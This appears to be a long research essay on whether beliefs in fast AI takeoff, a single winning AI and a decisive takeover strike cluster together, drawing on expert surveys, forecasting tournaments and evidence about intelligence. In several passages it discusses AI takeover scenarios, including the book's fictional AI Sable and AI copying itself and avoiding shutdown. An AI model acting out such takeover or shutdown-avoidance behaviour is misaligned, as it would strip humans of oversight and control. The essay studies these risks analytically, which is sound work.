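In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that humanity will get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe. In her September review, *More Was Possible*, Collier replied that this follows only if superintelligence is radically different from the AI that comes before it. If AI improves continuously, even quite fast, she argued, researchers can learn from the failures of weaker systems. She noted that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky had told her, in response to an earlier draft, that his arguments did not depend on fast takeoff.

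A MIRI researcher published a long reply that took Yudkowsky's side. Sable, the AI in the book's fictional takeover, cannot improve itself much until it has won. According to the researcher, the book limits Sable in this way to show that the danger doesn't require an intelligence explosion. The researcher compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers notice late. People have launched many spacecraft and know a great deal about them, but they would get only one real attempt to deflect the asteroid, because a miss would kill everyone.

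Collier admitted that she had considered several ideas, including foom, an intelligence explosion and radical discontinuity, and had chosen the most extreme wording, which was inaccurate. She still thought the story needed a large gap between Sable and earlier systems. Without one, she said, the book's case was perhaps plausible but not certain. The MIRI researcher agreed that the book does not prove that everyone would certainly die, and had already accepted that a long period with weaker AI would help.

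Collier and the MIRI researcher never settled how large a jump the Sable story contains. Sable becomes dangerous after thinking for sixteen hours overnight with the help of several new techniques, and Collier saw this as a break with everything before it. Another commenter replied that real models had gained about as many major techniques between generations. Collier and the MIRI researcher also read *AI 2027* differently. Collier saw rival systems that people have many chances to catch, while the MIRI researcher saw an intelligence explosion, though the scenario contains both.

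The largest remaining disagreement was about whether every misaligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to take over the world. Collier doubted it, partly because biologists had told her that the necessary bioengineering would take many slow experiments. The asteroid comparison assumes that every one would be, since an asteroid that size is deadly by definition. If some superintelligences tried and failed, people could learn from the attempts.

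The exchange bears on why the beliefs go together. Collier treats a sudden jump as a premise of the strike, so someone who reasons as she does and gives up either belief should become less sure of the other. Yudkowsky says he would still expect a strike without a sudden jump. If that is true, his confidence in a strike rests on what he thinks a superintelligence could do, however slowly it arrived. The common-cause explanation would predict this, though a person's account of his own reasoning is weak evidence.

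### The positions side by side

The table includes Hanson and Kulveit and colleagues for comparison, though neither position is mixed.

| Position | View of intelligence | Fast takeoff | Single winner | Decisive strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Compact | Yes, though it could take two years | Uncertain, since the method may spread | Yes |
| Dominance doctrine, in Amadori and colleagues | Neither view required | Yes | Yes | Possible, by people using AI |
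| *AI 2027* | Neither view required | Yes | No, two rival systems make a deal | Yes, after a delay |
| Buterin | Neither view required | Accepted for the sake of argument | No | Doubtful |
| Drexler | Many services | Possible | No | Unlikely |
| Kokotajlo in 2019 | Neither view required | No | At least a 30% chance that one could dominate | Possible |
| Christiano, in *What failure looks like* | Neither view required | No | No | Yes, by many systems, in one of two stories |
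| Critch | Neither view required | Either way | No | Not needed |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Neither view required | Not needed | No | No |
| Hanson | Many parts | No | No | No |

If each belief is a yes or no, there are eight combinations, and six have serious defenders among the writers discussed so far. Yudkowsky accepts all three beliefs and Hanson rejects all three. *AI 2027* describes a fast takeoff and a strike, but with two leading systems instead of a single winner. Drexler allows for fast progress with neither a winner nor a strike. Christiano defends the idea of a strike after slow progress. Others want a coalition of democracies to win the race and then rely on diplomacy. They accept a fast takeoff and something close to a single winner, but hope to avoid a strike.

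Both weak combinations pair slow progress with a single winner. Kokotajlo defended the version in which the winner could strike, then withdrew his main argument for it. None of these writers predicts a slow takeoff with a single winner that never strikes, although Kokotajlo mentioned that a well-meaning project might hold back and help the United Nations enforce a ban on rival projects. The gap fits Bostrom's argument, since rivals have time to catch up with a project that needs decades to get ahead.

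## What surveys and forecasting tournaments show about how the beliefs cluster

The table includes too few writers to show how often people hold mixed positions, and many people would hold them even if the beliefs had a strong common cause. Suppose half of all AI researchers hold the compact view, and each of them has an independent 80% chance of accepting each of the three beliefs, compared with 20% for everyone else. About 26% of researchers would then accept all three beliefs, 26% would reject all three, and 48% would hold a mixed position. If the beliefs were unrelated and each had the support of half the field, 75% would hold a mixed position. Distinguishing these cases requires asking many people about at least two of the beliefs.

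The usual measure of how closely two answers go together is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 if the answers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if neither tends to rise or fall with the other, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. In the example, each pair of beliefs has a correlation of 0.36.

### Two sets of attitudes among AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that attitudes tend to fall into two clusters. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The 111 who replied, about 10%, rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

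People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The rival "uncontrollable agent" view holds that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

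Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25 and unlikely to be due to chance. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Field chose the five statements in the two sets because they had the strongest correlations, so the pattern looks tidier than it would across all nine. Whether people thought some AIs might deserve moral concern, for example, correlated only weakly with their other answers. One link is nearly automatic, since a person who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated will seldom say that researchers should worry about them. The two sets of statements need not correspond to two groups of people, since respondents could be spread evenly between the two views.

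None of the nine statements concerns takeoff speed, a single winner or a decisive strike. The closest is the one about turning AIs off, because nobody who thinks this will always work can expect an AI to seize power by itself. But a person who rejects that statement could expect anything from a takeover in an afternoon to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

One result fits badly with Byrnes's version of the compact view. He expects superintelligence to come from a new method and doubts that language models will reach it. If his view were the usual source of worry about AI, the most worried people should be the most doubtful about current methods. But safety researchers agreed more than academics did (average ratings of 3.57 and 2.40) that existing machine learning approaches can produce artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that is better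 at scientific research than the best human scientists.

However, the safety group seems to have had only about seven people, since all of its averages are multiples of one-seventh. If their answers varied as much as everyone else's, the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.1 points. Field's statement also would not distinguish someone who thinks current methods already contain the simple core of intelligence from someone who thinks intelligence has many parts. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship program, and respondents who knew less of the safety literature worried less, which could reflect either what they read or whom they spend time with.

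### Speed and power in 25 interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) asked directly about runaway improvement. The authors invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

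Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could repeatedly improve themselves, but 16 raised technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, such as a shortage of computing power. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path from today's coding tools to automated research. Academics were more divided, and more of them thought automating research would take conceptual breakthroughs.

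Several interviewees tried to explain this split. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and where people remember decades of broken promises about AI, and one thought a researcher who talked about an intelligence explosion risked looking like a crackpot. People at the companies said they had watched progress up close and seen earlier objections fail. They also said that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies, while more skeptical interviewees pointed out that companies need to impress investors.

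The split gives Byrnes's version of the compact view no more support than Field's survey did. Researchers who took explosive progress most seriously generally expected it to come from steady improvements to current methods, while people who thought AI still needed a major new idea were more often skeptical of explosive progress.

Some interviewees also raised concentrated power, the concern in the interviews closest to the idea of a single winner. One former company researcher feared that the first organization to automate its research would gain permanent control over the future of AI. The paper's abstract lists concentrated power among the most frequent concerns, but only six interviewees raised it, compared with 17 who feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

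The interviews covered speed and power with the same people, but Field and colleagues counted each theme separately. Nine interviewees raised no technical doubts about explosive growth, and six worried about concentrated power. All six could be among the nine, or none of them. Interviewees who never mentioned a single winner may still expect one. Field alone developed the themes, and an AI system categorized many of the answers, so a second reader might have counted some of them differently.

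### One scenario that combines all three beliefs

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked about the fast takeover scenario itself. The survey went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause.

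In the "Superintelligence" scenario, named after Bostrom's book, a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two other scenarios come from Christiano's *What failure looks like*. In one of the remaining two, AI contributes to a disastrous war, and in the other, people deliberately misuse AI. Respondents could also assign some probability to "other scenarios".

The median estimate for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. So even specialists saw the classic takeover as only one of several dangers. Most respondents (69%) had also lowered their estimate of it since entering the field, though Clarke and colleagues caution that these respondents may simply have come to take other dangers more seriously.

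Individual respondents did favor some scenarios over others. Nearly nine in ten gave at least two scenarios a probability of 10% or less, and every scenario was given 70% or more by at least one respondent. But they were far from forming separate camps. If they had divided evenly into six groups, each certain of a different scenario, the average distance from the mean would have been about 28 percentage points. It was actually between 9 and 18 points across the scenarios, and 13 for the Superintelligence scenario. Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

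When a reader asked whether people who favored one scenario also favored another, Clarke reported only weak correlations between some of the scenarios. These are hard to interpret because the six probabilities had to add up to 100%, so raising one meant lowering at least one other. If all six varied by the same amount, the average correlation between them would have to be −0.2, whatever people believed. The instructions also told respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, which Clarke said could have weakened the correlations.

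The bigger obstacle is that the Superintelligence scenario combines a fast takeoff, a single winner and the power to take over. Someone who expected six companies to have fast takeoffs at the same time would have to give it a low probability, and so would someone who expected one AI to become dominant slowly. Their answers would not show which of the three beliefs each of them held.

### Forecasters who argued for eight weeks

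The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons, climate and biotechnology, and could discuss them in teams. The two groups disagreed widely about the main threats to humanity, and debate did little to reduce their disagreement.

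*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that later checks of the tournament found both groups had greatly underestimated AI progress up to 2025, and that people's accuracy on short-term questions did not correlate with their long-term beliefs. Forecasts of catastrophe are also a poor guide to the three beliefs. Someone may give a low probability because they expect slow progress, expect rivals to hold each other in check, or think an attack would fail.

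In April and May 2023, the institute recruited 22 people to find out why they disagreed. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

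The participants read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their views had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably did not cause the disagreement.

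The two groups also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point.

The longer-range forecasts are more informative about speed. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

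The institute identified four main disagreements between the groups: how long AI would take to far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. The disagreement about timing overlaps with takeoff speed, and the one about killing everyone overlaps with a decisive strike, but none of the four concerns a single winner. So the same people tended to be skeptical, or concerned, about matters close to two of the three beliefs.

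This is weak evidence about people in general, because the institute recruited from opposite ends of the debate. If the two groups' averages differ by two standard deviations on each of two questions, the answers will have a correlation of 0.5 across the combined sample, even if they are unrelated within each group. The correlation would be lower in a sample that included the many people with moderate views.

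The study also suggests other reasons these beliefs might cluster. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from what intelligent species have done, such as people driving many large mammals to extinction. Their belief about how much power intelligence gives could be true even if intelligence has thousands of parts. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Someone who trusts such arguments might accept both Yudkowsky's argument for a fast takeoff and Bostrom's for a single winner without thinking that intelligence is simple. One reader of the study offered a simpler explanation, which is that anyone who predicts a break with history has to make a longer argument.

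### A panel of 339 experts

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions to the same people about once a month. The panel has 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public.

Over the first three rounds, differences between experts made up 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other 49%. For example, experts forecast the share of American working hours in which people would use generative AI in 2030. The typical expert saw a 50% chance that it would be between 9% and 28%, and the middle half of experts' best guesses covered a similar range, from 9% to 30%.

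There is plenty of disagreement for a root view to explain, but the 51% does not show that such a view exists. Suppose four experts answer one question with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. On a second question, each might give the same answer again, for a correlation of 1, or they might answer 20%, 40%, 10% and 30%, for a correlation of 0. The amount of disagreement on each question is the same either way.

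Profession explains little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between groups of experts and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This result seems to conflict with the split between companies and universities in the 2025 interviews. But the panel's early questions covered topics such as driverless taxis, drug sales and electricity, and people can agree about those while disagreeing about runaway improvement.

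The early question that sounds most like one about takeoff had a serious flaw. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and in the rapid scenario AI could compress years of research into days or weeks. It asked experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but reported the answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. A critic pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 60% sure of rapid progress might expect nearly everyone to choose that scenario if it happens and nearly no one to if it does not, so they have no obvious way to report the 60%. In December 2025 the institute changed its wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

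Critics also complained that the slow scenario described rapid progress. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee and unload a dishwasher. One of the study's authors, who was not speaking for the institute, replied that the question had asked only for the best match, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened.

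The question is about how capable AI will be on one date, so even perfect wording would not have made it a measure of takeoff speed. Someone who expects AI to go from human level to superintelligence in a week, but not until 2045, should choose the slow scenario.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers Wave 4 of the institute's survey, from November and December 2025, which was designed to explore whether AI research by AI systems could set off an intelligence explosion. It reports on possible signs of one, including programming scores, hiring and the value of AI companies. The median expert gave an even chance that by the end of 2032 there would be three companies worth at least $10 billion each with five or fewer full-time employees. This forecast is relevant to how much a small group could achieve, but it describes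 three successful companies rather than a single winner.

Wave 4 also gives a reason not to treat the panel's forecasts as a guide to how AI itself will progress. The median expert expected the best score on one hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

In Wave 8 of its survey, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how much AI would affect society by 2040. Answers are on a scale that compares AI with earlier technologies. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters had answered the same question nine months earlier. The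 experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Overall, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. We would expect such stability if their answers came from a settled view of the world. But one point is a wide margin on this scale, where it separates credit cards from electricity.

Wave 9, in May and June 2026, provides the panel's best evidence that people connect speed with danger. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that, by 2100, a catastrophe related to AI will kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median expert forecast of 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists both explained that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

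That is a direct link between two beliefs, so they would go together even if every expert had the same view of intelligence. Considering only these two scenarios, an expert who gives rapid progress a 10% chance should put the overall risk at 2.8%, and one who gives it a 50% chance should put it at 6%.

The link looks too weak to explain the largest disagreements. In the 2023 study, the two groups' estimates differed by a factor of more than 100, while rapid progress raises the panel's estimate only fivefold. The comparison is rough because the 2023 figures are for existential catastrophe. An AI-related catastrophe also need not be a decisive strike, since an engineered disease or a war could kill as many people without giving anyone control.

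Another question in Wave 9 was about the concentration of power within countries. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. When rapid progress is not assumed, the median expert expects none of them to. But a country can become authoritarian without any AI project pulling ahead of the rest.

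### How much direct evidence there is

None of these studies reports separate answers from the same people about fast takeoff, a single winner and a decisive strike, or a correlation between any two of those beliefs. The idea that the three cluster therefore rests almost entirely on the published arguments of a few writers. The beliefs may still cluster, but nobody has measured how strongly.

The public data from the 2023 study let anyone check whether the people who expected one event also expected another, but they don't provide the correlations we need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data set lists each participant's forecasts under an alias. A skeptic called Eve, for instance, gave a 15% chance that AI would play a large part in major cyberattacks before 2030, and put the chance of human extinction from AI at 3% whether or not that happened. The events are near-term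 cruxes, and 22 people are too few for a precise estimate. If the correlation in this sample were 0.3, the true figure could plausibly be anything from −0.14 to 0.64.

The larger panel is more promising because the institute has answers from the same experts to many questions. It plans to look for "schools of thought", groups of people who answer in similar ways throughout. This could show whether experts who are optimistic about AI progress on one question tend to be optimistic on many others. It could not show whether the three beliefs go together unless the institute also asks about them.

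### A questionnaire that could test for one factor

A proper test would include several questions about each belief and several about intelligence itself. The table gives an example of each.

| What to measure | Example question |
|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | How likely is it that AI will go from matching an ordinary adult to far surpassing experts in nearly every field within six months? |
| Single winner | How likely is it that one project's AI will at some point be far more capable than everyone else's? |
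| Decisive strike | How likely is it that one or more AI systems, or people using them, will take control of the world before anyone can respond effectively? |
| Compact view | How likely is it that a single learning method, short enough to describe in a few pages, could match human experts in nearly every field? |
| Many-parts view | How likely is it that most future gains in AI will come from thousands of separate improvements that each matter little? |

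Each question must cover one belief without assuming the others. If a question about a strike also mentioned a sudden jump in ability or a lone AI, it would repeat the problem with the Superintelligence scenario.

The answer format also affects people's estimates. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. People who habitually give high or low numbers could therefore create correlations that have nothing to do with AI. Questions about unrelated events would help to identify these people.

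Researchers could then use factor analysis, which checks whether one hidden quantity can account for the correlations among many answers. In the simplest version, each answer has a "loading", which is its correlation with the hidden factor. If that factor is the only thing connecting two answers, their correlation is the product of their loadings. Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for fast takeoff, 0.7 for a single winner and 0.6 for a decisive strike. The correlations should then be

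fast takeoff and single winner: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

fast takeoff and decisive strike: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

single winner and decisive strike: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

These three correlations alone cannot test for a common factor, because three loadings can usually be found that reproduce them exactly. A fourth measure solves the problem. If a score for the compact view has a loading of 0.5, its correlations with the three beliefs should be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. There are three ways to split the four measures into two pairs, and multiplying the two correlations gives the same result each time:

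0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.42 × 0.40 = 0.168

If a single factor explains all the correlations, these products must be equal, apart from sampling error. Suppose many people also argue directly from a fast takeoff to a single winner, as Bostrom does, and this raises the correlation between those two beliefs from 0.56 to 0.75. The product on the left becomes 0.225, and a single factor can no longer explain the correlations.

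Even if a factor did fit, it might be something other than the compact view, such as general worry about AI, trust in long arguments or a shared circle of friends, so the questionnaire should measure these too. If the compact view does lie behind the three beliefs, they should no longer predict one another among people with the same view of intelligence, as in the office example.

With the loadings above, holding the compact-view score constant lowers the correlation between fast takeoff and a single winner only from 0.56 to 0.49. A drop this small would mean either that something else is the main reason the two beliefs go together, or that the score is a poor measure of what people think about intelligence. Asking several questions about the compact view would help researchers tell which, because they could check how well the answers agree and correct for measurement error.

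To measure how directly the beliefs are linked, the questionnaire could ask each person how likely a single winner is if takeoff lasts three weeks, and how likely if it lasts ten years. People who follow Bostrom's argument should give a much higher probability in the first case. The compact view supports a single winner less clearly, since a simple method is also easier to copy. If the compact view underlies the other beliefs, it should probably correlate more strongly with belief in a fast takeoff than with belief in a single winner.

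The institute's panel is already large enough for this. With 339 people, a measured correlation of 0.3 would put the true value between about 0.20 and 0.39. Unlike a single survey, the panel also lets the institute question the same people again after new evidence about how simple intelligence is. If the compact view causes the other beliefs, people who change their minds about it should also change their beliefs about takeoff speed, a single winner and a decisive strike. If only their estimates of takeoff speed change, the other two beliefs must have another source.

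## What brains and AI systems show about how compact intelligence is

To judge whether the compact view is right, we need evidence from existing minds, namely brains and AI systems, because a survey can only show who holds the view. The evidence is easier to weigh if we divide the view into three claims. The simple-method claim is that a short description can specify something that can learn to do what people do. The carry-over claim is that ability gained in one field brings ability in others. The easy-gains claim is that once such a method works, large improvements take little further research or computing power.

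Any of these could be true without the others. Natural selection, for example, is a simple method, but it took billions of years to produce a human brain. A large university is good at nearly everything, but hiring a better chemist doesn't improve its history research.

### How much room the genome leaves

Byrnes's main evidence for a simple method is that the cortex looks much the same everywhere. Experiments on ferrets give this some support. In work published in 2000, Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could see with them. But their vision was poorer than normal, and the cells formed less orderly maps than those in the visual cortex. One region of cortex can therefore learn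 another's job, though each region seems to start with some advantage at its own.

The cortex is also only part of the brain. Some of Byrnes's readers suspect that the cortex does roughly what transformers already do, building a model that predicts what comes next. They suspect that language models mainly lack something like the older brain structures beneath the cortex. If so, human-level AI might be a language model with several additions, and there would be no separate simple core to find.

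The size of the genome only loosely limits how complex the brain's inborn design can be. If a tenth of the genome's 750 megabytes does something useful, that is 75 megabytes, or nearly two million lines of code at 40 characters a line. That is too little to list what an adult knows, as Yudkowsky argued, but enough for 1,000 specialized modules of almost 2,000 lines each. Even if nine-tenths of the useful part built the rest of the body, each module could still have nearly 200 lines. The limit is therefore compatible with both Yudkowsky's ten insights and Hanson's thousands of parts.

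Brains therefore support a weak form of the simple-method claim, that a learner can be far shorter than what it learns, but they don't show that a few principles are enough.

### Better brains or better teachers

People have achieved far more than chimpanzees, despite having very similar genes. On the compact view, this is because people have better brains. The rival explanation is that people pass knowledge on to one another.

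In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues published a comparison of 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical problems, which involved space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social problems, such as copying a solution that someone had demonstrated, the children got about 74% right and the chimpanzees 36%. We would expect this if learning from others was the special human advantage. However, a two-year-old's brain is far from fully developed. Ten-year-olds would do much better on the physical problems too, and we cannot tell from this comparison how much of that improvement would come from brain growth and how much from eight more years of teaching.

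Byrnes points to Nicaraguan Sign Language as evidence for the brain's own contribution. Deaf children who had no grammatical language to copy created one together after new schools brought them into contact in the late 1970s, and younger pupils then made it richer. The case shows the brain's power to learn, but it also shows knowledge building up within a group.

In the 2011 debate, Hanson imagined people with better-designed brains living alone in a forest, and thought the rest of us would still outcompete them because we have so much more accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky answered that humans outcompeted animals that had a head start of millions of years. Hanson is probably right about the people in the forest, but an AI system's makers can give it most of what people have written. If accumulated knowledge is the main source of human power, AI depends more on people at the start, but it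 could still catch up quickly.

### Why one score can summarize many abilities

AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that a single factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in publicly available models' scores on standard tests. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI also found one dominant factor, along with a smaller second one. Models that scored high on the second factor were good at long computer tasks but weaker at mathematics and interpreting images.

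Hanson pointed out in 2014 that a general factor would appear even if a mind's modules varied independently, because most tasks use many modules at once. A general factor is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that ability carries over between fields.

Suppose AI models have ten modules, and how good a model is at one has nothing to do with how good it is at the rest. Five tests each measure the average quality of eight modules. One test leaves out modules 1 and 2, another leaves out 3 and 4, and so on. Any two tests have six of their eight modules in common, so if all the modules vary equally, the correlation between the tests is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. The general factor's share of the variation is then

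(1 + 4 × 0.75) ÷ 5 = 0.8

The factor's share is 80%, about the same as in the real models, although these imaginary models have no general ability. Improving module 1 by 10 points would raise four of the tests by only 1.25 points each. If each test used just two modules and shared none with the others, the factor's share would fall to 20%, the lowest possible with five tests.

Money could produce the same pattern. A company that buys more computing power and data usually gets a model that is better at everything, so the general factor partly measures the size of the budget. Similarly, rich countries have both better roads and better hospitals because they can spend more on each, even though better roads don't cure patients. High correlations between test scores are therefore weak evidence that improvement at one task carries over to others.

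### Broad ability and odd failures in 2026

AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are more impressive than any correlation. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, starts its list of them in May, when AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of further results. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof must give people understanding, which they think these proofs do not. That is a serious concern for mathematicians, but it has little bearing on what AI can do.

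Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Models of the same general kind also write software and break historical codes. AFP reported that an engineer used one to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours.

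The Riemann proof draws on an unusually wide range of mathematics. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador divides mathematics into 35 fields and maps five computer-checked proofs, two found with AI and three by people. He reports that the Riemann proof has steps in 12 fields and that 29% of the links between its steps join different fields, both the highest figures of the five. The numbers are rough, because Zador is not a mathematician and a program sorted the steps partly by the names of the files they were in.

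A system that can use twelve fields in one argument has an ability that a university lacks, because the university's chemists and historians are different people. But Claude had learned from the literature of all twelve fields, which is different from becoming good at one field by studying another.

Yudkowsky drew a broader conclusion from the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making AI better. This is plausible, and alarming if true, but it is a claim about a way of training. Somebody, or some AI system, may still have to build the tests for each new field, and Hanson could accept that.

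AI systems also have strange gaps in their abilities. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already gotten wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. A model that slipped at random 3% of the time would also get five answers in a row right only 86% of the time, so the drop alone doesn't reveal a blind spot. But visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than with text. If all ability came from one source, a system that can reason through number theory should not need so much separate help to read a picture.

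So skill in one field carries over to others, but only partly. The carry-over seems strongest between text-based fields with answers a computer can check, and weaker between reasoning and sight.

### How the predictions of 2008 turned out

About fifteen years after Yudkowsky and Hanson began their debate, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the predictions from the debate that events had since tested. It compared how surprised a believer in each view would have been. Hanson came out slightly ahead overall.

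| Question | Better prediction, according to the scoring | Doubts about the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no | Few |
| Would AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who said yes | Both men were very unsure of the dates |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson, who said yes | Developers still train most models afresh |
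| Would one project's improvements help other projects? | Hanson, who said yes | Few |
| Would algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who stressed hardware | Some newer, smaller models match older, larger ones |
| Could AI do without human knowledge? | Unclear | It depends on whether games or language models are the better guide |
| Would a few big insights be enough? | Hanson, who expected many small ones | AI designs turned out simple and general |

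The evidence on computing power is the most damaging to the claim that gains in intelligence take few resources. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person. But from 2012 to 2020, the computing power developers used to train AI systems doubled every six months, a 65,000-fold increase, and most of the progress depended on it. Yudkowsky can still argue that a better algorithm would have made this increase unnecessary. That remains possible but untested, because nobody has found such an algorithm.

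Yudkowsky's best evidence on human knowledge is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that became better than any person at the board game Go without studying human games. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly. According to the scoring, later programs for the more complicated video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 needed human data to get started. This is true of StarCraft II, but OpenAI's Dota program learned by playing against itself, so the games support Yudkowsky more than the scoring suggests. Language models support Hanson's view, since they start from an enormous amount of human writing.

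Yudkowsky has also said that models like GPT-3 vindicated him, because a simple design worked across many fields. The scorer looked for that prediction in the text of the debate and could not find it. Yudkowsky had predicted that human-level AI would work in many fields, but such an AI could still have had a complicated design. One commenter on the scoring gave Yudkowsky a clear advantage on general designs and early arrival, and Hanson a clear advantage on computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output. That is probably the fairest summary, and it supports the compact view on how AI learns and the many-parts view on what progress costs.

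The exercise depends on one person's choice of which statements to count. It was also done when GPT-4 was new, before AI did much of the research at the companies that develop it.

### Byrnes's example after the proof

In 2025 Byrnes had to explain how a simple core of intelligence could exist if well-funded researchers had failed to find it. One of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. He did not think this meant that the proof had to be extraordinarily complicated, since many proofs turn out to be elegant.

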